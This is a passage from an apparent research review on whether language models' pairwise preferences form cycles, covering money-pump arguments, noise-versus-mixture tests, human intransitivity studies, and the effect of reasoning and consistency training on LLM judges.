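A is above B in the first and third rankings, so the answer "A" has probability 0.6. B is above C in the first two rankings, and C is above A in the last three, so "B" and "C" also have probability 0.6 in those comparisons. With greedy selection, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's pattern from the opening section, with possible rankings in place of voters.

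The argument requires these probabilities to be semantically coherent, meaning that the answers to different questions reflect a single underlying view, here the four weighted rankings. It also requires the model to spread its probability over several rankings. Goldstein says that enough spread guarantees at least one cycle.

A model can spread its probability over every ranking of three options without its most likely answers forming a cycle. If the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.4 and each of the other five has 0.12, the model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each with a probability of 0.64. Any judge that fits the Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model spreads its probability over all rankings, and its most likely answers never form a cycle. If the six probabilities are random, with every combination equally likely, only one combination in 16 produces a cycle. A model that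 compares thousands of options may well have a cycle somewhere, but only evidence about its answers can show that, including evidence on whether they mix several orderings.

The argument also cannot explain cycles in which the model is confident of every choice. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2 and cannot all exceed two thirds. If a semantically coherent model gives each of its choices a probability above two thirds, greedy selection cannot produce a cycle. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% suggests that most of its choices are well above this limit, so the mechanism could affect only the closest ones.

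Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain because a model predicts human text most accurately by assigning intermediate probabilities. This describes base models well, but developers then train chatbots to give answers that earn approval or solve a task, which can push the probability of one answer close to 1. Goldstein treats this later training as irrelevant to the argument, although it bears directly on the premise that models stay uncertain.

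Drawing a ranking at random for each answer makes contradictions easier to produce. Two possible rankings are not always enough for a cycle, although Goldstein says they are. If the model is uncertain only between A, B, C and A, C, B, A always wins and no cycle can occur. A dealer could still make money by charging the model to swap B for C and, after a different draw, to swap back. The model loses money in this case because its answer to the same question changes, and it could avoid the loss by always giving its most probable answer.

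Real models also violate semantic coherence, for instance whenever their choice depends on which option comes first. This weakens the link between the argument and the cycles researchers observe, which may come from position or wording instead. A model that violates semantic coherence could also avoid a cycle by answering two comparisons and then giving whatever third answer is consistent with them, even if its other probabilities favour the opposite answer. Goldstein accepts this possibility but expects it to make the model worse at predicting text.

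The argument applies to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier choices and make later ones fit, and Goldstein grants that nothing in its design then prevents consistency. He suggests that people might use money pumps to drain resources from an AI system that had turned against them, and that short conversations could make such systems safer. This would work only if the model had no record of its earlier trades, and a system that manages resources would normally keep one.

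## Are the contradictions random noise or do they have a structure?

Much of the inconsistency is not random. In small open-weight models, a single ordering with equal random error on every option cannot reproduce the win rates, even when the wording and the order of presentation stay fixed. The structure is less clear. Chawla and colleagues argue that each model mixes several coherent orderings, but in a stricter test on other models, most sets of answers fit no mixture of orderings.

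### What noise would look like

According to the noise hypothesis, a model has one ordering of the options, and each answer adds random error. Contradictions should then occur mostly among nearly equal options, as they did for the text judges that Brocai and Becker tested. Cycles should also become rarer when each pair is decided by the majority of more answers. If A beats B in 60% of answers, a single answer is wrong 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 answers is wrong only about 2% of the time.

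Repeating a judgement averages out only the errors that vary between repetitions. A model might misjudge a pair of essays because of an odd phrase in the prompt, and it could make the same mistake a hundred times. Such an error may be accidental, but removing it requires changing the prompt rather than sampling more.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' preferences among films, addresses both kinds of error. Each model sees the same comparison ten times at temperature zero, and passes if its answers agree at least 95% of the time on average. The paper then compares the share of cyclic triples with two simulated baselines, one that answers by flipping a fair coin and one that draws answers from the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the model's own choices. A share below the coin-flip baseline is evidence of some order, and a share above the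 Bradley–Terry baseline means the model contradicts itself more than Bradley–Terry noise around that order would cause.

### Testing for a single ordering

The second baseline depends on the Bradley–Terry curve, so an error in the curve could be mistaken for structure. Chawla and colleagues avoid that assumption. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

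They first put the items in order of average win rate. For every triple i, j, k in that order, they then measured how far the rates fall short of strong stochastic transitivity:

deficit = max(0, max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik).

The opening section's rates of 70%, 80% and 60% give a deficit of 0.2. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triples. Even a judge with perfectly ordered preferences would have a positive average, because chance surpluses don't offset chance shortfalls.

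To find out how large that average would be, the researchers fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a win probability. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% for a gap of zero. They used it to generate 1,000 artificial data sets with the same number of answers per pair. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real deficit was larger than chance would explain.

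The test was repeated within eight fixed conditions, each with one wording and one order of presentation. The excess deficit appeared in every condition for all 27 reported combinations, and every test was significant at the 5% level. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. Mixing different wordings therefore cannot be the whole cause of the excess.

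But fixing the order of presentation leaves any position effect in place and can even create a cycle. Suppose C's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above A's, and whichever item comes first gets a bonus of 1.5. If the prompts show A before B, B before C and A before C, a Bradley–Terry judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 62% of the time. Pooling both orders restores the ranking C, B, A, as it would for any bonus that is the same for every pair. The actual pooled data also failed the test in nearly all cases, so a uniform position bonus can't explain the result.

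The labels are a weaker control. In the published procedure, each pair gets two random letters and keeps them through all wordings and orders. A bias towards certain letters therefore does not favour any item overall, but it favours the same item every time a given pair is compared. This effect differs between pairs, which is enough to violate strong stochastic transitivity without a second ordering. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for this but concentrate on wording and order.

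The rejected hypothesis is also narrower than it may sound. Strong stochastic transitivity follows if every item has one score and the noise is independent and identically distributed. Chawla and colleagues call such models random-utility models, but economists use that term for any model in which the values vary at random, including models where some values vary more than others. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues allows such differences, so the test does not rule it out, although Chawla and colleagues list it among the approaches they argue against.

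### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model, like a parliament, contains several preference orderings, and that it draws on one of them for each answer. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and later training adds feedback from many annotators, so there may be no single point of view to recover.

Their mixture model has three steps. It picks ordering k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it then flips a fair coin, because models sometimes say that they are choosing at random. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores. The chance that i beats j under ordering k is

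p_ij = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(score of i − score of j)),

and the overall chance is the average over orderings, weighted by π_k.

The invented example below has three orderings, each with scores of 4, 2 and 0 from best to worst.

| Ordering | Share of answers | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 88% | 88% | 2% |
| B, C, A | 35% | 2% | 88% | 88% |
| C, A, B | 25% | 88% | 2% | 88% |
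| Weighted average | | 58% | 67% | 54% |
| With coin flips in a fifth of answers | | 56% | 63% | 53% |

Every ordering is coherent, but the majorities form a cycle, and further sampling only makes the cycle more certain.

To test whether extra orderings help, Chawla and colleagues hid all answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden win rates. They repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and the isotopes, and small or absent on jokes and cities. This is better evidence of structure than the deficit test, because an accidental error on one pair doesn't help predict the answers on another.

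The next table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 2 if two orderings have equal weight and about 1.4 if their weights are 90% and 10%. Brackets show the median excess deficit in percentage points. An asterisk marks fits that failed the researchers' checks on the fitting procedure.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Isotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 1.64* (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) | 4.08 (2.1) |
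| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) | 1.99 (1.9) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) | 1.00 (4.1) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) | 1.00 (3.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 3.49* (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) | 1.00 (7.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (3.9) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) | 4.48 (5.5) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.02) | 2.97* (not reported) |

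One ordering is enough for eight of the 28 fits, yet all eight combinations have more contradiction than equal noise allows. OLMo on isotopes has one ordering and an excess of 7.7 points, while DeepSeek on the same task has about four orderings and an excess of 2.1. The number of orderings and the excess have a correlation of only about 0.3 across the 27 combinations with both figures. This comparison is rough because the counts come from pooled answers and the excesses from single conditions, but hidden orderings evidently don't account for all of the contradictions.

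The highest counts also call for caution. The fit allowed at most five orderings, and two results are close to that limit. In simulations with known answers, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. A count near five may mean that the fitted model is using every available ordering to fit irregularities it cannot describe.

Some of the orderings make sense as values. In human answers to the car dilemmas, the largest component (59% of the weight) favors protecting children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favors protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 has two main orderings that match neither human component, and the two models' overall rankings are almost unrelated.

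Disputed values can't explain the results on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main ordering. Triples that include Denver break strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple. Qwen 2.5 has a similar problem with Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning errors concentrated on particular items.

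A single ordering could also explain Denver's results if Denver's value were very uncertain. Denver would then beat large cities too often and lose to small ones too often, much as it does in the mixture. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated noise from multiple orderings. They compare the mixture only with models that give every item the same noise, and a Thurstonian model that allows unequal noise would be a fairer comparison. They also have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the language models, and suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

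### A stricter test of the mixture

If a model draws one ordering per answer, its win rates must obey the limit that ruled out confident cycles in Goldstein's argument:

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1.

Under the triangle inequality, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contradictions in five models' judgements were random or structured. Each prompt described two wrongs and asked which was worse, for example a woman throwing her cat across a room or a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs of principles, and came in six blocks of decreasing severity. Each pair was presented in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.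 The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, so the results contained no sampling noise.

They looked for a mixture of the 5,040 possible orderings of the seven principles that would reproduce each set's 21 probabilities, and found one for only 13 of the 60 sets. Bradley–Terry choices and coin flips are also mixtures of orderings, so the model of Chawla and colleagues cannot fit the other 47 sets either, however many components it has.

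A single ordering did better, but on an easier test. The majority choices formed a ranking in 36 sets. Random majorities would do so in about 1 in 400 sets, so the models' choices were far from arbitrary. But only 8 of the 36 rankings had a probability of at least 90% for every choice, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. In the 24 sets without a ranking, the majority choices were not transitive even though there was no sampling noise.

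The test of the mixture counts even small departures as failures. If two links have probabilities of 95%, the third must have at least 90%, so a set with 88% fails just as one with 20% does. Wasson and colleagues report the number of failures but not their size, so some of the 47 sets may have come close to passing. The two studies also used different models, and Wasson and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering.

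Position is a likely cause of many failures. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or which triples contradicted it. In one of Grok's blocks, physical harm moved from the most serious violation to the second-least serious. Each set used only one presentation order, so a fixed position bonus could produce a cycle, as in the example above.

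When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's own sets. Averaging itself partly explains the passes on the mixture test. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. For the same reason, a mixture should fit more easily in Chawla and colleagues' main analysis, which pools four wordings and two orders, than in any single condition.

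Averaging preference rates across conditions can produce a cycle even when the majority preferences in each condition form a consistent ranking. Suppose that in one condition A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, while in another the rates are 20%, 90% and 0%. The first condition gives the ranking A, B, C and the second gives B, C, A. But the average rates are 55%, 75% and 45%, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

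### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over noise and structure in human choices for more than fifty years. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles of preference. He offered students five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. He expected them to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

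Eight of 18 students showed signs of this pattern in a first session, and Tversky had those eight make every comparison 20 times. One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of comparisons between neighbours, but in only 15% of comparisons between the two extremes. Six of the eight students' majority choices formed cycles in the predicted direction, and five of the results were significant by Tversky's statistical test. Equal random errors would have produced cycles in both directions.

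Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, replied that a person whose majority choices form a cycle may still have transitive preferences at every moment. Their example is an adviser who always meets a student at the place nearest to her classroom. She ranks the places by distance each day, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her majority choices over a term form a cycle.

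They therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality, using statistics suited to such limits, and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. The student described above chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time and the third over the fifth 60% of the time. A mixture would require the student to choose the first over the fifth at least 30% of the time. The student did so only 15% of the time, but with 20 answers that shortfall could be due to chance. In their own experiment, 18 people each judged three sets of gambles. Only one person violated the limit, in two sets, which is no more than chance would produce in 54 tests.

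Counting cycles would have made one person's answers look random, because 49 of 200 triples were cyclic, about the rate expected from coin flips. Yet those answers fitted a mixture of orderings perfectly. This supports Regenwetter and colleagues' warning against counting cycles, but passing the mixture test can also be weak evidence that someone has preferences. Coin flips are an equal mixture of all orderings, so a person with no preferences would tend to pass too.

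Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that win rates lose important information, and contrasts the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues with one based on whole patterns of answers. Suppose a third of a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, another third has the reverse cycle, and the rest rank A above B and B above C. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two thirds of the time. These rates pass every test of transitivity, although two thirds of the group has cyclic preferences.

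*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) uses data from 100 people who answered every question twice. The analysis assigns each person a true preference pattern and each question its own error rate. Someone who gives the same cycle both times is unlikely to have done so by error. For one triple of gambles, 26 people repeated one cycle and nobody repeated the reverse. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 triples, with an estimated 34% to 51% of participants having cyclic preferences. However, the error model fitted poorly for the triple with the strongest evidence.

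The dispute also concerns whether one person's repeated answers are independent, as the tests of Regenwetter and colleagues assume. Birnbaum reported that they are not. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) countered that his tests had unknown error rates and that the results did not replicate. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) was still comparing explanations for cycles in human preferences.

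Part of this dispute does not arise for language models. Separate calls share no memory, so repeated answers to a fixed prompt are independent by design. This also rules out Birnbaum's remedy, because the pattern of answers across three separate calls contains no information beyond the three win rates. A mixture of orderings in separate calls therefore only describes those rates. To show that an ordering is real, researchers would need to find something that selects it, such as a role in the prompt or a line of reasoning, and then check that the model follows the same ordering through many comparisons.

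*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on Tversky's gambles and some variants. It found only 11 instances of substantial evidence against transitivity across 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format, all in versions trained for chat. The base models may have satisfied transitivity partly because they answered close to 50–50. The prompts also stated the probabilities as fractions or percentages, which made the small differences that Tversky had obscured easy to see.

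### What separates the possible causes

How high the win rates around a cycle can add up depends on whether a model switches between several orderings or combines several criteria in each judgement. If it picks one criterion at random for each answer and follows that criterion's ordering, the three rates (A over B, B over C and C over A) can add up to at most 200%. If it weighs all the criteria every time, as in the three-essay example, it can make all three choices with certainty, and the rates can add up to 300%.

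Tversky describes a fixed rule that produces contradictory choices without any random error. An employer prefers the more intelligent applicant, but if two applicants' intelligence scores differ by 3 points or less, the employer treats them as equal, because the scores are unreliable, and chooses the more experienced one. Suppose applicant A scores 120 and has six years of experience, B scores 123 and has four, and C scores 126 and has two. The employer picks A over B and B over C for their experience, but C over A for intelligence.

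| Cause | Effect on win rates | How to reduce or detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal random error around one ordering | Cycles only in small samples | Ask each question more often |
| More error on some options than on others | Majorities form a ranking, but strong stochastic transitivity can fail | Fit a separate error size for each option |
| One of several orderings per answer | Majority cycles with rates that sum to at most 200% | Look for prompts that select one ordering |
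| Several criteria in every answer | Cycles that can be nearly certain | Score each option separately |
| Position or labels | Cycles that change with the layout | Average over both orders and many labels |

Correlated errors belong in the second row with unequal ones. They arise when the same feature affects the judgement of several options, such as a theme shared by two jokes. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the majorities still form a ranking if the errors follow bell curves. The cycle that Chawla and colleagues found among the athlete, the executive and the old woman therefore needs another explanation, unless it is an accident of one pair or its labels.

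A model can rank the same options differently when the question changes, as the choices and prices in the gamble study suggest. One wording in the film study is about what would suit an audience, and it was expected to give a different ranking from the wordings about quality. Pooling answers to such different questions mixes their rankings, even if the model is perfectly consistent within each question. This cannot explain the contradictions that Chawla and colleagues found within a single wording, but it could add to the contradictions in pooled data.

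Position effects have the most direct support because researchers can test them experimentally by reversing the order of the options, while the evidence for the other explanations depends on how well a statistical model fits the data. Multiple orderings are plausible for some models and tasks, but unequal noise could explain part of the same evidence. None of these studies compares all five causes on the same answers. A useful first step would be to repeat the comparisons of Chawla and colleagues with new labels on every call and count the cycles whose rates add up to more than 200%, which no mixture of orderings can produce.

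## Do more reasoning and training for consistency remove the contradictions?

More reasoning and training for consistency both reduce contradictions in some settings, but neither has removed them. Models that reason before answering are more consistent when they choose between gambles for money. LLM judges that write an explanation before giving a verdict are often less consistent, even when they become more accurate. Training a judge on data with contradictions removed makes it more consistent but hardly changes how often it agrees with people.

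### Reasoning about money

Expected-utility theory sets out four conditions, or axioms, under which a person's choices between gambles maximise the average value of some utility function. They are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if gamble L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence requires that the preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions.

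Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

- For completeness, each question came in both orders, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it declined to compare the options or if its answer changed with the order.
- For transitivity, the models compared all three pairs in a triple. One triple consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent and causing a death.
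- For continuity, the choice was between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and a model should switch to the gamble only once.
- For independence, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. In the continuity and independence tests, models were instructed to maximise their money, so the right answers follow from arithmetic, and satisfying the axioms more often also means making fewer mistakes. Answers to the moral questions can't be checked this way, and a model that answered "Indifferent" to everything would pass the transitivity test.

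The continuity test is also weaker than the axiom. A model that took the sure $20 unless the chance of $30 was exactly 100% would switch once and pass the test while violating continuity. No finite list of questions could rule out such a violation.

The gain in consistency probably comes from calculation. Tak and colleagues examined Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, most closely. With reasoning switched on, it took a gamble almost exactly when the expected winnings exceeded the sure amount, although the prompt did not tell it to maximise anything. Choices made by giving each option a single number and comparing those numbers cannot form a cycle.

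Some contradictions remained even when the questions involved money. Qwen3 4B set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, whereas people usually do the reverse. The model's pattern is more dangerous because a dealer could exploit it. If the model would pay $12 for a mug and sell it for $8, the dealer could sell it the mug, buy it back and keep $4 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful makes models set modest selling prices. Qwen3 4B also set lower compensation for longer delays, an error that the larger Qwen3 8B did not make. In the gamble study, reasoning reduced the disagreement between choices and prices but did not remove it. In the ladder study, reasoning made some preferences steadier, partly by making them flatter.

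Reasoning can also lead a model to a plain mistake. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B whether it is morally better to save one life for certain or to take an action that saves five lives with a 25% chance and three lives otherwise. The second option is better because it always saves at least three people. When the prompt told the model to act afraid, it correctly calculated that the second option saves 3.5 lives on average, but after going back and forth at length it chose to save one. When the prompt told it to act angry, it chose the second option.

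Emotional prompts lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly, but the fearful prompt made Qwen3 4B refuse nearly every gamble. A few words in a prompt can therefore change a model's preferences while leaving them mostly consistent.

### Reasoning before judging a text

The results differ for LLM judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, either directly or after writing a short explanation. The researchers combined the two orders either by taking the verdict from each and recording a tie if they differed, or by averaging the probabilities that the judge gave to each verdict.

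The table shows their results on MT-Bench, a set of questions with human verdicts on the answers. A triple counts as contradictory if A beats B, and B beats or ties with C, but A does not beat C.

| Judge | Orders combined by | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with explanation | Contradictory triples, direct | Contradictory triples, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | verdicts | 85.6% | 86.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
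| GPT-4o | probabilities | 85.9% | 87.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | verdicts | 63.0% | 76.2% | 21.8% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | probabilities | 76.5% | 80.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |

Explanations raised both accuracy and the contradiction rate in every row. The increases for GPT-4o are tiny. On MT-Bench, which has 3,200 triples (160 prompts with six answers each), a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% is only from about 10 triples to about 22. The choice between verdicts and probabilities matters far more, because averaging probabilities removes most of the ties that order effects create.

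Explanations do not always improve accuracy either. On RewardBench, another collection of answers with known preferences, they raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. Both comparisons used averaged probabilities.

Liu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced consistency much more in ten older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The models compared summaries for coherence, documents for relevance and events for their order in time. The share of five-item groups without a cycle fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and did not change in the other. For GPT-3.5 on summaries, it fell from 82.5% to 63.3%.

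Agreement with human labels also fell in 25 of the 30 combinations, so reasoning usually reduced both agreement and transitivity in these models. In the other five, agreement rose while transitivity fell, as happened with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on MT-Bench. For example, DeepSeek-V2's agreement with human labels on summaries rose from 72.7% to 74.9%, but its share of groups without a cycle fell from 93.1% to 79.4%.

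### How accuracy and contradictions can rise together

Part of the explanation is that the two measures use different comparisons. Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which every human judge chose the same winner. A triple can also include pairs on which the human judges disagreed. Writing an explanation may raise accuracy by helping a model notice a factual error in a clearly worse answer, while making its verdicts on close pairs less stable.

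Writing an explanation before the verdict also makes a judge model more confident. GPT-4o often divided its probability between the two verdicts when it gave no explanation, but after writing one it put nearly all of it on the verdict that the explanation had reached. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of its judgements fell from 0.114 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a judge that answers directly gives A a 55% chance against B, B a 55% chance against C, and A a 60% chance against C. These probabilities rank the answers A, B, C. Now suppose the judge first writes an explanation for each pair, favouring each answer at the same rates, and then puts all its probability on the answer it favoured. About 24% of such triples will be cycles (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.60), almost as many as coin flips would produce. The direct probabilities were only slight preferences,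 but they formed a consistent ranking, which is often lost when the judge commits fully to one answer in each pair.

GPT-4o's position effects also became smaller on average but more extreme when it explained its judgements. Swapping the two answers moved its judgement by an average of 0.132 without an explanation and 0.108 with one, but the average squared shift, which gives more weight to large changes, rose from 0.056 to 0.100. The average shift and the average squared shift can be this close only if most shifts are near 0 or 1, so with explanations GPT-4o completely reversed roughly one verdict in ten and hardly changed the rest.

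Liu and colleagues suggest that contradictions may also arise because the model applies a slightly different standard in each explanation. It may focus on an essay's evidence in one explanation and on style in the next. Each verdict can then be sensible, and even more accurate than a snap judgement, while the verdicts together form a cycle like that of the three essays in the opening section.

This would also explain the contrast with gambles. A model can compare any two gambles by their expected winnings, and reasoning helps it do so, but there is no such formula for the quality of a text. The type of reasoning also differed, since the judges wrote a brief explanation on request, whereas Tak and colleagues used models that developers had trained to reason at length. Testing the same reasoning models on both gambles and texts would show which difference matters more.

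### Removing contradictions from the training data

Developers often train a small judge on a larger model's verdicts, and it may learn the larger model's contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose filtering out these contradictions before training. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare 14 chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval questions, showing it each pair in both orders.

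Each question has its own tournament graph, with a point for every answer and an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison. If the verdict changed with the order of the answers, arrows run both ways and the pair counts as a tie.

The method then finds strongly connected components, which are groups of answers in which following the arrows leads from any member to any other. All the answers in a cycle belong to the same group. A strict ranking has no such groups because its arrows lead only upwards. The method excludes groups of two answers and groups in which every pair is tied.

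Inside each remaining group, the method discards the existing arrows and ranks the answers by their number of wins. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The arrows lead from A to D to C to B and back to A, so all four answers form one group. A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so the new order ties A and B at the top and C and D at the bottom.

ELSPR keeps only the original verdicts that agree with the new order, which here are A over C, B over C and B over D. It drops D over A, which contradicts the new order, and A over B and C over D, which the new order makes ties. The filter can therefore discard sound verdicts along with faulty ones. In the experiment, it kept about 80% of the training data.

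Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the full data, on the filtered data and, as a control, on a random 80% of the data. Each judge compared the answers of seven other chatbots. The table shows the share of answers that fell into a contradictory group, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Judge | Answers in contradictory groups |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max, the source of the verdicts | 68.0% |
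| Qwen2.5 7B trained on all verdicts | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained on a random 80% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained on filtered verdicts | 46.7% |

The control shows that the gain comes from removing those particular verdicts, not from training on less data. The gain also carried over to new questions. Across all combinations of training and test questions, filtering reduced the average share from 64.3% to 50.5%.

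These percentages are far higher than the cycle rates in earlier sections because one unstable verdict can affect many answers. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict between the best and the worst depends on which one it sees first. That pair counts as a tie, and this one tie among 21 pairs links all seven answers into a single group, so the percentage is 100%.

The judges' accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority of human annotators, barely changed. It rose from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Their teacher model, Qwen2.5-Max, agreed with people 68.9% of the time, so the filtered judges contradicted themselves much less than their teacher but were no better at predicting human preferences. Liao and colleagues' training on lists of rules, described earlier, also improved consistency, but there is no evidence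 on whether it improved accuracy.

### Adding consistent comparisons

Liu and colleagues earlier tried to improve consistency by adding comparisons. They measured commutativity and negation invariance as well as the share of groups without a cycle. Commutativity is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same item in both orders. Negation invariance is the share of comparisons in which the judge reverses its answer when the question is reversed, for example from "Which summary is more coherent?" to "Which summary is less coherent?"

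A model can do well on one measure of consistency and badly on another. When Llama 3 8B compared summaries, its preferences had no cycle in 91% of groups of five summaries. But when the question was reversed, the model reversed its answer only 49% of the time, about as often as a judge answering at random would.

Their training method, REPAIR, starts from 14,800 human comparisons of summaries. To imitate careless labelling, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random. They then ranked the summaries by

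(wins − losses) / comparisons,

so a summary with three wins and one loss scores 0.5. From the ranking they generated all the comparisons it implied, which gave 30,900 consistent examples. Adding the reversed questions doubled this to 61,800. They trained Llama 3 8B on each version and tested it on 200 new cases.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Groups of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | Correct reversal |
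|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Labels with 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Ordinary training on human labels, even noisy ones, produced most of the improvement and raised both accuracy and consistency. Making the data consistent with REPAIR raised transitivity by another 3.5 points but did not improve accuracy. REPAIR also doubled the number of examples, so part of that gain may come from the larger data set. The model learned to handle reversed questions only when the training data included them, which suggests that models learn particular forms of consistency rather than consistency in general.

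### Penalties for incoherence

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising incoherence among a model's answers. It relies on representation theorems, under which behaviour satisfies certain axioms exactly when some well-defined objective can explain it. If a set of answers satisfies the axioms, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate that standard of rationality. Developers could generate the questions automatically, would need no human labels, and could use the penalties to evaluate or train a model.

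One penalty concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. A bettor can sell it two tickets, one that pays 50 cents if it rains and one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. At the model's own probabilities the tickets are worth 30 and 25 cents, so the bettor collects 55 cents, pays out 50 whatever the weather, and keeps 5. The penalty is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most one dollar:

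L = max over stakes b of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(eᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and eᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. A negative stake means the bettor sells the ticket. In the example, L is 0.05. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, L is zero exactly when the stated probabilities fit some probability distribution.

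Another penalty applies to contradictory purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $8, so each choice implies that it prefers the basket it bought, and the two choices contradict each other. Andrews measures the size of such a contradiction by shrinking the budgets used in the comparison until the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink to 80%, or $8, so the penalty is 0.2.

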